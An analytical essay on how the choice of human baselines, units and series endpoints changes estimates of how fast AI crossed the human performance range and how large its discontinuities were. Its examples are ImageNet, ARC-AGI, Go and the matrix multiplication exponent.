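Some catalog entries record a departure from the earlier trend in machine performance. AlexNet's lead of three to six years is one of these, and it can be calculated without knowing how well people recognise pictures. Other entries record how quickly machines passed through the human range, from a weak human score to a strong one, so they depend on the human baseline at both ends.

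A series can have one kind of entry without the other. Suppose a program gains exactly 2 points a year for fifty years, and people score between 60 and 70 on the same test. The program passes through the human range in five years and never departs from its trend. In general:

time to cross the human range = (strong human score − weak human score) ÷ yearly progress

If the researcher had tested a more uniform group of people, who scored between 64 and 66, the crossing would have taken one year. The program's history would be the same, but it would seem much more dramatic to a reader.

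AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the range of human performance on several tasks. Its wiki page *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease, and a separate page covers ImageNet. Some tasks have too few human scores to measure this. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question posed by AI Impacts, researchers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so it is hard to tell when the programs surpassed an ordinary player.

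### The people behind the ImageNet dates

AI Impacts divided the history of image classification into three stretches. Machines took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained human, from LeNet, a 1998 network, to AlexNet in 2012. They took 3 more years to reach the level of a trained human, with ResNet in 2015, which had a top-5 error of about 4.5 percent. The third stretch is the 5 years from 2015 to 2020. It doesn't end at a human score, so it gets longer every year and doesn't measure how long machines took to cross the human range.

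The untrained score comes from five people, a mix of AI Impacts members and their friends, who did the ImageNet task. They had no time limit, and each stopped when they ran out of patience for improving their guesses. Their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 percent, with a median of 81 percent, which is an error of 19 percent. AI Impacts notes that this was not a random sample.

AI Impacts took its trained score from one person, A1, the better of two annotators tested in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A1 practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, with an error of 5.1 percent. The other annotator, A2, practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0 percent. Almost half of A2's mistakes came from not noticing that the right answer was among the thousand options.

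Since the contest's winning errors are public, anyone can work out when machines would have overtaken each person:

| Human score | Error | First year a machine did better |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five untrained people | 26% | 2011 |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 2012 |
| A2, after 100 practice pictures | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best of the five untrained people | 11% | 2014 |
| A1, after 500 practice pictures | 5.1% | 2015 |
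| A1 and A2 together, if either was right | 2.4% | 2017 at the earliest |

If A2 is the trained human, machines take one year instead of three to go from untrained to trained human performance. If the two annotators together are the trained baseline, machines take at least five. The best untrained person did slightly better than A2, so a researcher who happened to pick those two would find that machines overtook the trained human first.

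Small samples account for much of this spread. Even if the five untrained people had been a random sample, the range from their lowest to their highest score would have only a 94 percent chance of containing the population's true median. Baselines within that range give crossing dates anywhere from 2011 to 2014. The combined score of 2.4 percent comes from five mistakes in 204 pictures, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 6 percent.

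People have also disagreed about what kind of person A1 represents. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that ImageNet programs took three years to go from the first attempt to beginner level, two more to reach the level of an average human and two more to become superhuman. Its "average human" level is A1's 5.1 percent error rate, which AI Impacts uses for a trained human. Its "beginner" level is the error rate of a program that made about twice as many errors as A1. A footnote in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) warns that the human performance figure for ImageNet comes from one person and doesn't represent a large population.

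### Later tests of people on ImageNet

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more careful comparison. They first changed the scoring. Top-5 error allows five guesses, and ImageNet has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a program can get every turtle right without telling them apart. The usual alternative checks one guess against one official label, which is too strict because about a fifth of the pictures have more than one correct answer. Three of the researchers reviewed every label that 72 models had proposed for about 40,000 pictures and marked all the correct ones. The new scoring allowed one guess per picture and accepted any correct label.

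Five of the researchers took the test themselves. They practised for about two months, consulted a dog show judge and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. Their scores on 1,000 pictures ranged from 91.9 to 97.3 percent, and the best model scored 95.5 percent. The researchers concluded that only the latest models of 2020 were on a par with the best of the five. All five scored 3 to 9 percent higher than the models of early 2015, when researchers first claimed superhuman accuracy.

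Three of the five participants had seen the test pictures while reviewing labels, which could have inflated their scores. They waited six months before starting to practise, and the two who had never seen the pictures did about as well, one of them getting the top score. Shankar and colleagues think longer training would have raised the scores, so the test may still understate human ability.

On a second set of pictures, gathered in the same way as the first, the people's scores changed by no more than a point, while every model's score fell by 5 to 8 points. The best model fell to 89.6 percent, below the weakest of the five people, who scored 91.1. So the date when models overtake people also depends on whether the models are tested on the benchmark they were developed for or on new pictures.

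Machines have since passed the best of those five people on the original pictures. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every apparent mistake by two strong models and found that nearly half weren't mistakes. With corrected labels, the better model scored 98.6 percent and the best human 97.4 percent. On inanimate objects the human was still ahead, by 99.0 to 98.8 percent, a difference of about one picture in this sample.

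The trained-human date for ImageNet is therefore 2015, 2020 or 2022, depending on the test. AI Impacts' starting date of 2012 is based on untrained people's scores on the older, more lenient top-5 test, so combining it with the 2020 or 2022 date would wrongly stretch the three-year passage to eight or ten years. A fair estimate would need untrained people's scores on the newer test.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the pictures from 2012 that researchers use for testing and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. The new labels raise the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percent, but raise those of general models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 percent. Relabelling can change the slope of a series because newer kinds of model gain more from it than older ones.

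People's answers are also less settled than a published human score suggests. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) had trained annotators re-examine nearly 3,000 difficult pictures with anonymous suggestions, which included their own earlier labels and the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For about half the pictures, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Anyone who tests people today should therefore record whether the participants could see a model's answers.

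### The chart that scales scores to human performance

Many people know the human range from a single chart in which a dozen coloured lines climb towards a horizontal line marked "human performance". Researchers first drew it in 2021, and a version in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 blog post from an AI company, gives the formula:

scaled score = (machine's score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

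The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a machine matches the human score. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies these values by 100, so its lines start at −100. Adding 100 to the multiplied values gives a chart that runs from 0 at the start to 100 at human level.

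The scaling makes it impossible to compare slopes between benchmarks. Suppose people score 90 on two tests and programs gain 5 points a year on both. If the first program on one test scored 40, its line takes ten years to reach human level. If the first program on the other scored 80, its line takes two years and looks five times as steep, only because that program started closer to the human score.

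A weak human baseline also makes the line steeper. The best ImageNet error fell by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. If the line starts at the best 2010 entry, AlexNet closed 41 percent of the gap to A1 that year, and 58 percent of the gap to A2, the weaker baseline.

The choice of human baseline doesn't affect the size of a departure from trend. AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity by dividing the new gain by the earlier yearly rate, and scaling divides both by the same number, which cancels out. AlexNet is about three years ahead of a straight-line trend whether the human error is 5.1 percent, 12.0 percent or unknown. A researcher can measure discontinuities from the scaled chart or the raw scores, provided she doesn't compare the slopes of the lines.

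The human baseline represents different people on different benchmarks. According to the AI Index 2019 report, machines passed non-expert human performance on GLUE, a set of language tests, in June 2019, thirteen months after its release. For SuperGLUE, the harder replacement, researchers paid online workers to answer a sample of the questions and got a human score of 89.8. The usual human score for ImageNet comes from a single annotator, known as A1.

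Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls that is also on the chart, shows how a revised human score can reverse a finding of human parity. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their program had reached human parity in transcribing the calls, because it and the professional transcribers they tested both got 5.9 percent of the words wrong. In March 2017, IBM researchers tested transcribers again and found an error of 5.1 percent. IBM's own program, at 5.5 percent, was better than Microsoft's but still worse than people. Microsoft's program reached 5.1 percent that August, so the new human score delayed human parity by ten months.

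The chart also leaves out many benchmarks, because each one needs a human score and Contextual AI chose well-known ones. Our World in Data's version has 12 benchmarks and stops in 2023. It doesn't include ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the best score rose only from 20 percent in 2020 to about 34 percent in early 2024. Its line would have been one of the flattest on the chart's scale.

Other compilers have dropped series for being flat. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a member of the AI Index team says they analysed some 50 benchmarks for one year's report and used just over 20, leaving some out because there had been so little progress. This is reasonable in a report on the year's news, but anyone who builds a catalog from such a report's series is selecting on the outcome, because a series that has just gone flat has had no recent jump.

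### Revised human scores for ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has had more human baselines than most benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark's designers want puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, so an accurate human score is especially important to them.

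Two people tried the private puzzles in the first version, from 2019, and scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In a separate study, people averaged 83.8 percent on 40 of the easier training puzzles. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, then tested 1,729 online workers across all 800 public puzzles. The workers averaged 76.2 percent on the training set and 64.2 percent on the harder evaluation set.

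People averaged 64.2 percent with three tries per puzzle, 60.2 percent with two, and 47.8 percent with one. Testing more people didn't remove all the uncertainty, because about a quarter of the people who started on the evaluation set left before finishing. If they had failed everything they skipped, the three-try average would have been 55.9 percent, and if they had solved it all, it would have been 68.9 percent.

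In late 2024, the best contest entries scored about 55 percent. A preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computing. The preview passed the online workers' average on one, two or three tries, and with the extra computing it also passed the 83.8 percent baseline. It never reached the 97 and 98 percent scored by the two original testers. Raising the human baseline from 60 to 84 percent hardly changes the date when AI passes it, because scores jumped past both values at once. At the pace of 2020 to early 2024, roughly 4 points a year, the same change would have moved the date by about six years. The choice of baseline matters most when scores rise steadily, because a difference of a few points can then move the date by years.

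*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 407 people in person on the second version. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. The ARC Prize leaderboard then gave the human panel a score of 100 percent, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle, or part of it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that no one person is known to have scored that high.

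The same sessions support at least five human scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by puzzle, after the designers removed unsuitable ones |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, after the same removal |
| 62% | Successful attempts at everything tried, including puzzles later removed |
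| 53% or lower | The LessWrong post's estimate for the 120 hidden puzzles used to rank models |

The designers kept a puzzle only if two people solved at least part of it, which guaranteed the 100 percent human baseline. The rule also lets in some puzzles that most people can't solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more succeed.

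The post also questions how hard people tried. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so the most profitable strategy was to skip difficult puzzles and look for easier ones. The average may therefore understate what the same people could do with more time. The post also suggests that some puzzles have several reasonable answers, so even a perfect solver would have to guess. That ambiguity now seems unlikely to explain most of the failures, since Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85 percent. By then machines had passed every human score in the table except the 100 percent.

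In the third version, a solver explores small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions it needs. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 people, again in paid 90-minute sessions. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for each level of a game is:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine's actions)²

The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the foundation replaced the second-best human on each level with the median human as the baseline. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person 20, a program that took 20 actions would have scored 25 percent on that level before the change and 100 percent after it. The foundation reports that the change, together with a higher cap on each level's score, added only half a percentage point to total scores.

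The foundation had a good reason for the change. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could prevent a player from getting the best possible score, so the second-best human's score partly reflected luck. But it changed the baseline after people had submitted nearly a million results. A catalog that includes this series should recalculate the earlier scores under the new rule or treat the change as a break in the series.

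In the foundation's example, the "median human" is the median among players who completed the level, so people who gave up don't count. In one of the 25 public games, only 2 of 14 players got to the end, so the baseline for its last level is based on those two. Across all the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games is true in the sense it intends, that at least two people beat each one.

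### Experts, average people or a range

The best argument for an expert baseline is that untrained people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. An untrained person taking the ImageNet test may see the dog clearly but not know that the list has more than a hundred breeds. Experts are also the right comparison for anyone who wants to know when a machine could do skilled work.

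*TasteVal* (2026) shows how much effort a strong expert baseline takes. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well people and AI systems choose machine learning experiments. They recruited 24 researchers with experience related to the tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding program as the AI systems, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently.

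Using the best human attempt as the baseline sets a high standard, which rises with the number of people who try. On average, the best of two people drawn at random from a group is at the group's 67th percentile, the best of three at the 75th and the best of ten at the 91st. "The best human" in a catalog can therefore mean anyone from a slightly above-average person to an exceptional one. The median doesn't tend to rise as the sample grows.

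One argument for using average people as the baseline is stability. Researchers can test hundreds of them and repeat the test later, but they may struggle to find ten experts. Average people are also the natural comparison for tests like ARC-AGI, which was designed to need no special knowledge. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, none of the background characteristics that Chollet and colleagues recorded, such as occupation or programming experience, was clearly related to performance. But online workers may be bored or in a hurry, so a low average can reflect poor motivation as much as poor ability.

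Reporting a range avoids having to choose a single human baseline, and it is the only sensible way to describe AI's passage through the range of human performance. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It estimates that on technical and scientific tests the leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will pass top performers in October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The dates for passing "human" performance therefore span about five years. The paper warns that human data are sparse and that researchers haven't collected them consistently across levels of difficulty, so the order of the dates is probably more reliable than the dates themselves.

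A range of human scores takes more work to produce than a single score and is harder to quote, and many benchmarks have only one human score. For those benchmarks, a catalog can give the date when AI reached that score and say whose score it was, but it should not say how long AI took to cross the human range. For the other benchmarks, the median and a high percentile, such as the 90th, are better ends for the range than the scores of the worst and best people who happened to take part.

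### Fixing the baseline before looking at the machine's curve

As with the candidate pool, the safest course is to write one rule for the whole catalog before looking up any dates, because someone who knows the machine's history can find a human score to fit almost any crossing date. The rule should cover the following:

1. Which people count, how many there must be, and how much practice they get.
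2. How much time, how many tries and what payment they have, and whether they may use AI.
3. Which scores mark the two ends of the human range, and how people who give up count.
4. Which questions and scoring method both people and machines must share.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for much of this information. A report with a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. The standard leaves the choice of people to the researchers, but a catalog builder can use its items as columns in her table.

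Thirty people is a reasonable minimum for a human baseline. In a random sample of thirty, the true median lies between the 10th and 21st scores with about 95 percent confidence. With only five people, the comparable interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, which is usually much wider. Very few published baselines include thirty people, especially those that use experts, so the minimum could be lower for experts, with those entries marked as weak.

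The cataloger will usually use human scores that other people collected, often in the same paper that announced the machine's success. She should gather every published human score that meets her rule and report the earliest and latest dates on which machines passed those scores. If her rule accepted any one person's top-5 score, however little that person had practised, ImageNet's entry would be "2011 to 2015". If it required at least 500 practice pictures, the entry would be "2015, one person".

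When someone publishes a new human score later, the cataloger should add it under the same rule and keep the old one visible. If she changes the rule for one series, she has to change it for all of them, including those where the change makes AI progress look slower. She can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the AI performance curves to apply the rule, which takes little effort and catches cases where its wording leaves room for choice.

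## Choosing where a series starts, where it ends and its unit

Researchers who agree on the human baseline can still disagree about how fast machines reached it, because they may choose different units or endpoints. The endpoints are the first and last points of the stretch of a series over which they judge the pace. Depending on these choices, a catalog of jumps can include or leave out computer Go or matrix multiplication, even though the facts are the same.

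### Go in thirty years or in six months

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), computer Go took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Dating both ends took some judgement. The first Go program dates from 1968, but early programs didn't enter human tournaments, so nobody rated them. Grace relied on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Programs may have reached that level years earlier, so the crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years.

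Grace ended the stretch in 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, which doesn't prove that it was the better player. But by October DeepMind had a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win even 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, or odds of about 1 to 8, the October version's advantage of about 8 to 1 over the May version should have made it at least his equal.

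The blogger Scott Alexander has given a very different account of the speed of progress in the same game. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game. By March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. This six-month account is accurate, but it starts at professional level, which is already near the top of the human range. It also skips the years from 2011 to 2015, when the best programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs.

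| The clock starts when programs | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Play better than human beginners (by 1987) | A program is the best player in the world (2017) | Over 30 years |
| Need a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old (1997) | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (2016) | About 18 years |
| Reach 5 dan, a strong amateur rank (2011) | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (2016) | 5 years |
| Have never beaten a professional (September 2015) | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March 2016) | 6 months |

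The longest time in the table is at least sixty times the shortest, so a cataloger who takes the Go entry from someone else's account needs to find out which row it comes from.

### How far ahead of its trend Go was

The size of the jump in Go depends on similar choices. In the 2021 discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano calculated it twice, first in stones. In Go, the weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Programs had gained about a stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan. DeepMind estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 was another 4 or 5 stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power. This gain is close to what the trend predicted.

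DeepMind's later programs were much further ahead. For these Christiano switched to Elo points, the rating unit used in chess, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. He thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind rated what he calls AlphaZero, the self-taught program of October 2017, about 3,200 points above the 2012 system. So:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

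16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of schedule

He then took off at least two years because the new program used more computing power when it played. He also thought that ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences at the top. That left 7 to 9 years, and he later settled on about 10, which is exactly AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Small changes to the calculation push Go over the line or back under it:

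| Choice | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| 200 Elo points a year, ending in October 2017 | 11 |
| The same, with a trend of 230 points a year | 9 |
| The same, ending with the version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 | 9 |
| The same, less two years for computing power | 9 |
| Ending with the first AlphaGo, in October 2015 | 1 to 2 |

The 230 in the second row comes from DeepMind's conversion of one stone into 230 points, so a trend of one stone a year is slightly steeper than Christiano's 200 points a year. The break-even trend is about 213 points a year, and nobody knows the true rate that precisely, because Go has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list. In the third row, 89 wins in 100 games corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, so ending the series five months earlier removes nearly two years of progress.

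Listing more versions of the program can also make the jump disappear, because AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity for each new record separately. On Christiano's figures, the first AlphaGo was about two years ahead of trend, and the program of October 2017 was about nine years ahead of what one would then have expected. Both fall short of the ten-year threshold. A catalog that listed only the 2012 system and the 2017 program would report one jump of 11 years, but if it also listed the first AlphaGo, it would report none.

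### Stones or Elo points

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and suspected that the top ranks in Go might be closer together in stones than in Elo points. He would not have been shocked if a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. If the top ranks are that close in stones, a program could become vastly better at winning games without a handicap while its strength in stones barely changed, and a graph in stones would flatten the part of the history that people were arguing about.

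Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, the gap between players one stone apart at ordinary amateur level. Yudkowsky accepted that. The objection still matters to anyone who uses a ready-made graph in stones or ranks, because the top professional ranks are much closer together in strength than amateur ranks. A cataloger who counted each professional rank as a full step would get a different jump from the same games.

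Elo points seem the better unit for Go, since they describe how often one player beats another and need no assumption about handicaps. Their weakness is that a top program's rating may depend on games against its own earlier versions. Christiano's change of unit raised his estimate, but some of the increase came from correcting an earlier mistake, since he had understated how much DeepMind gained between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

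### Matrix multiplication

Go is hard to classify because its records are sparse. Matrix multiplication has an exact value for every step since 1969, but estimates of its jump still range from 14 to about 1,000 years of progress.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the method taught at school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and researchers have been lowering the exponent ever since. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) brought it to 2.371177 in August 2026 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated bound of 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. In *Matrix Multiplication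 from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) independently proved the 9/4 bound and built the algorithm explicitly, which OpenAI had not done.

The exponent dropped by 0.1212, from 2.371177 to 2.25. If the stretch before the drop starts in 1990, when the record was 2.375477, the exponent had fallen by only 0.0043 in 36 years, or 0.00012 a year. At that rate, the drop equals about 1,010 years of progress. If the stretch starts with Strassen, the exponent had fallen by 0.4362 in 57 years, or 0.0077 a year, and the same drop equals about 16 years of progress.

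Other starting points give other answers. These figures use the dates and bounds listed by Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*:

| First point of the stretch | Fall in the exponent per year | Years ahead of trend in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 (2.8074) | 0.0077 | 16 |
| 1978 (2.796) | 0.0089 | 14 |
| 1981 (2.522) | 0.0034 | 36 |
| 1990 (2.3755) | 0.00012 | 1,010 |
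| 2021 (2.37286) | 0.00034 | 360 |

The result passes the ten-year threshold from every start in the table, but it reaches a hundred years, the threshold for a large jump, only from the last two. If the cataloger leaves out the August paper, the series ends at the previous record, 2.371339, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in print in 2025. The jump measured from 1969 is then 13 years if she dates that record to 2024 and 15 if she dates it to 2025.

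A forecaster in 1990 would instead have been surprised by how late the result came. The exponent had fallen by 0.43 in the 21 years since Strassen, or 0.021 a year. At that rate, it would have reached 9/4 in 1996, thirty years before the 2026 result.

AI Impacts' method nonetheless favours starting in 1990, because the group splits a history into separate stretches where the pace clearly changed, and here it changed a great deal. François Le Gall, who once held the record, said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that gains since 1987 had been "small" and "extremely difficult to obtain". The slow trend lasted decades and had an identifiable cause, since every improvement in that period refined one technique, the laser method. The series should therefore start in 1990 if the question is whether anyone could have predicted 9/4 from the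 curve.

But the thousand-year figure reflects the stall more than the size of the new result. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage lowered the exponent from 2.7799 to 2.522, a drop of 0.258, which is more than twice the drop in 2026. The exponent had been falling by 0.0027 a year in the decade after Strassen, and at that rate his result was about 92 years ahead of trend. The 2026 drop scores eleven times as high because it came after a longer standstill. When a series has barely moved, the years formula divides by a number close to zero, so the result can be almost any large number. For such a series, a cataloger should publish the size of the gain next to the years.

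### Where the matrix series ends

A catalog that stopped at the end of August 2026 would have a very smooth series. Dupont and colleagues set the August record partly with AI. They designed a better way to search for good bounds, then refined it with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. Together these steps lowered the exponent by 0.00016, or about 1.3 years of progress at the rate since 1990. Between one and two years had passed since the previous record, so the August record was on trend. Another record, two months later, was a thousand years ahead of the trend.

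Even a source from October can omit the jump. Zadeh's paper, dated 6 October, reports an exponent of 2.37115924, four days after OpenAI released the 9/4 bound. Its table of past improvements leaves out both OpenAI results, so a curve copied from it would fall by hundredths of a thousandth to the end and show no discontinuity. Zadeh's figure would not appear on a complete record curve, because a better one already existed. Tables at the front of research papers are a convenient source of dated records, but their compilers choose the entries to put one result in context, so a cataloger should check the last few rows against a second list.

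The two OpenAI bounds came days apart, which raises another question about the end of the series, whether to count them as one entry or two. If they are two entries, then at the rate since 1990 the step to 2.258 is about 950 years ahead of trend and the step from there to 2.25 is another 67 years ahead, so one burst of work produces two substantial discontinuities. If the series starts in 1969, the steps are 15 years and one year ahead, and only the first would count as substantial. It seems sensible to merge records set by the same group within a few weeks, provided the rule applies to every series in the catalog.

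### What the exponent leaves out

The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices grow without limit. If nothing else differed, lowering it from 2.371177 to 2.25 would cut the work by a factor of 2.3 for matrices with a thousand rows and 5.3 for those with a million. But Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it saves nothing on any matrix a computer could hold. A series that tracked the time computers take to multiply two matrices would therefore show no jump in October 2026.

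Both units are valid. Mathematicians have followed the exponent for half a century, so nobody picked it to make the AI result look better, and it is a fair measure of progress on a hard mathematical question. A reader interested in the practical effects of AI needs the other series.

Progress can also be measured as the distance left to the best possible value, as AI Impacts did with the logarithm of the ImageNet error. This unit is only as reliable as people's guess about where that value lies. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Measured as a percentage fall in the distance above 2, the 9/4 result is 29 years ahead of the trend since 1969, instead of 16, and over 1,200 years ahead of the trend since 1990. On 24 November, as Maier reports, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. By that result,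 9/4 is the floor, so the distance should be measured from 9/4, and it had already fallen to zero. A series that shrinks by a steady percentage never reaches zero, so the jump is infinite in that unit.

### When a machine can do a task "at all"

People who worry about AI for much the same reasons have also disagreed about where a series should start. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, argues that superhuman AI built soon would probably bring catastrophe. It claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it.

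Ryan Greenblatt replied that this has been false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, recognising a dog in a picture and buying things on websites. He wrote that it becomes mostly true of Go if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals, but he considered that meaning very cherry-picked. He also asked whether "very soon afterwards" was supposed to cover ten years.

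A defender of the essay agreed that its wording was hyperbolic and gave his own dates. He said programs played Go tolerably by 2009 and were far better than people about eight years later. The same progress took about 40 years in chess and about five in spotting dogs, starting with AlexNet in 2012. He still thought the essay was right that many people wrongly believe skilled humans are close to the limit of what is possible.

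He also argued that the original claim holds for a narrow enough job. Suppose an employer needs pictures of dogs sorted with less than 10 percent error, and a skilled person who is trying makes about 5 percent. AlexNet can't do that job. A network from 2014 or 2015 can, and it is faster and cheaper than any person and unaffected by boredom. For the employer, the machine suddenly goes from useless to the obvious choice.

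That is a reasonable description of what an employer sees, but the crossing looks fast because the employer's minimum is high. The imaginary program from earlier gains 2 points a year and crosses the human range of 60 to 70 points in five years. For an employer who accepts nothing below 69, it goes from unacceptable to better than anyone on the staff in six months. With a minimum of 70, the crossing takes no time. Any steady series will show a sudden crossing if the starting level is set high enough.

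Go players had uses for weaker programs too. One said in the same discussion that people were training against the program Zen in 2011, when it was 5 dan, and that by 2014 programs were useful even to people preparing for professional certification. He added that if there had been serious money in Go, strong programs would have arrived earlier and taken longer to get from one of those levels to the other. This is close to Christiano's argument that crowded fields progress smoothly.

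Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, explained why the start matters to the larger argument. If machines about as good as people exist for several years before machines that are far better, everyone will have seen by then that AI is a huge deal, and researchers will have been able to study the human-level systems and use them for safety work. Another defender of the essay thought that a window of two or three years probably wouldn't change the outcome, and that a short introduction for newcomers needn't discuss it.

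On the narrower question of how long crossings have taken, the evidence favors Greenblatt. AI Impacts gives over 30 years for draughts and for Go, around 50 for chess and about 20 for StarCraft, against 3 for ImageNet. These are older tasks, and newer systems may cross faster, but a catalog that starts timing every task at professional level would hide the difference. The cataloger should decide what "at all" means for the whole catalog and state the skill level in terms others can check, such as "beats half of the people who learned the game last month".

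### Crossings that haven't finished

The end of a crossing is harder to handle than the start, because some crossings haven't ended yet. Draughts and StarCraft look alike on AI Impacts' list, but only the draughts entry runs to superhuman level. For StarCraft, a 1998 strategy game, Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years "from beginner to superhuman", ending in 2018. He bases that end on the win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a strong professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. But Korzekwa says only that the win suggests a broadly high professional level, and he adds that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is limited to the speed at which a human can give commands.

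On that evidence, the entry should read "more than 20 years, unfinished in 2018". The start date is also uncertain because it rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought a program playing by the same rules as a person could have beaten a new player from the beginning.

A catalog that collects only completed crossings leaves out the slow ones. This distorts the catalog more than a single mislabelled entry would. Suppose machines reached beginner level on ten tasks in 2000. Three of the crossings take 5 years, three take 15 and four take 40, so the average is 22 years. A list compiled in 2020 would include only the six completed crossings, which average 10 years.

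Listing only completed crossings causes the most error for recent tasks. If machines reached beginner level on a task in 2020, a list made in 2026 can include the crossing only if it took six years or less. Such a catalog will show crossings getting faster over time even if nothing has changed. The quick progress of the last few years makes it plausible that crossings really are getting faster, but a list of completed ones can't establish it.

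The time limit that suits failed imports also works for crossings. A cataloger can enter every task on which machines have reached beginner level and record the time so far for the unfinished ones. She can then take the tasks that reached beginner level at least ten years ago and calculate what share machines crossed within ten years. In the invented example that share is 3 out of 10, while counting only completed crossings would give 3 out of 6.

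This requires a list of tasks on which machines still perform worse than the best people. These tasks are easy to overlook because nobody has announced a machine victory. AI researchers' published lists of unsolved problems in their fields are one place to find them.

### Benchmarks with no room left

Unfinished crossings make progress look too fast, but series that stop at a ceiling make it look too slow, because they can't show a large jump however good the next system is. If the best score on a test is 95 out of 100 and has been rising by 2 points a year, a perfect score a year later is 2.5 years of progress, or 1.5 years ahead of trend. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity after one year would require a gain of 22 points, so a test with a record above 78 couldn't show one.

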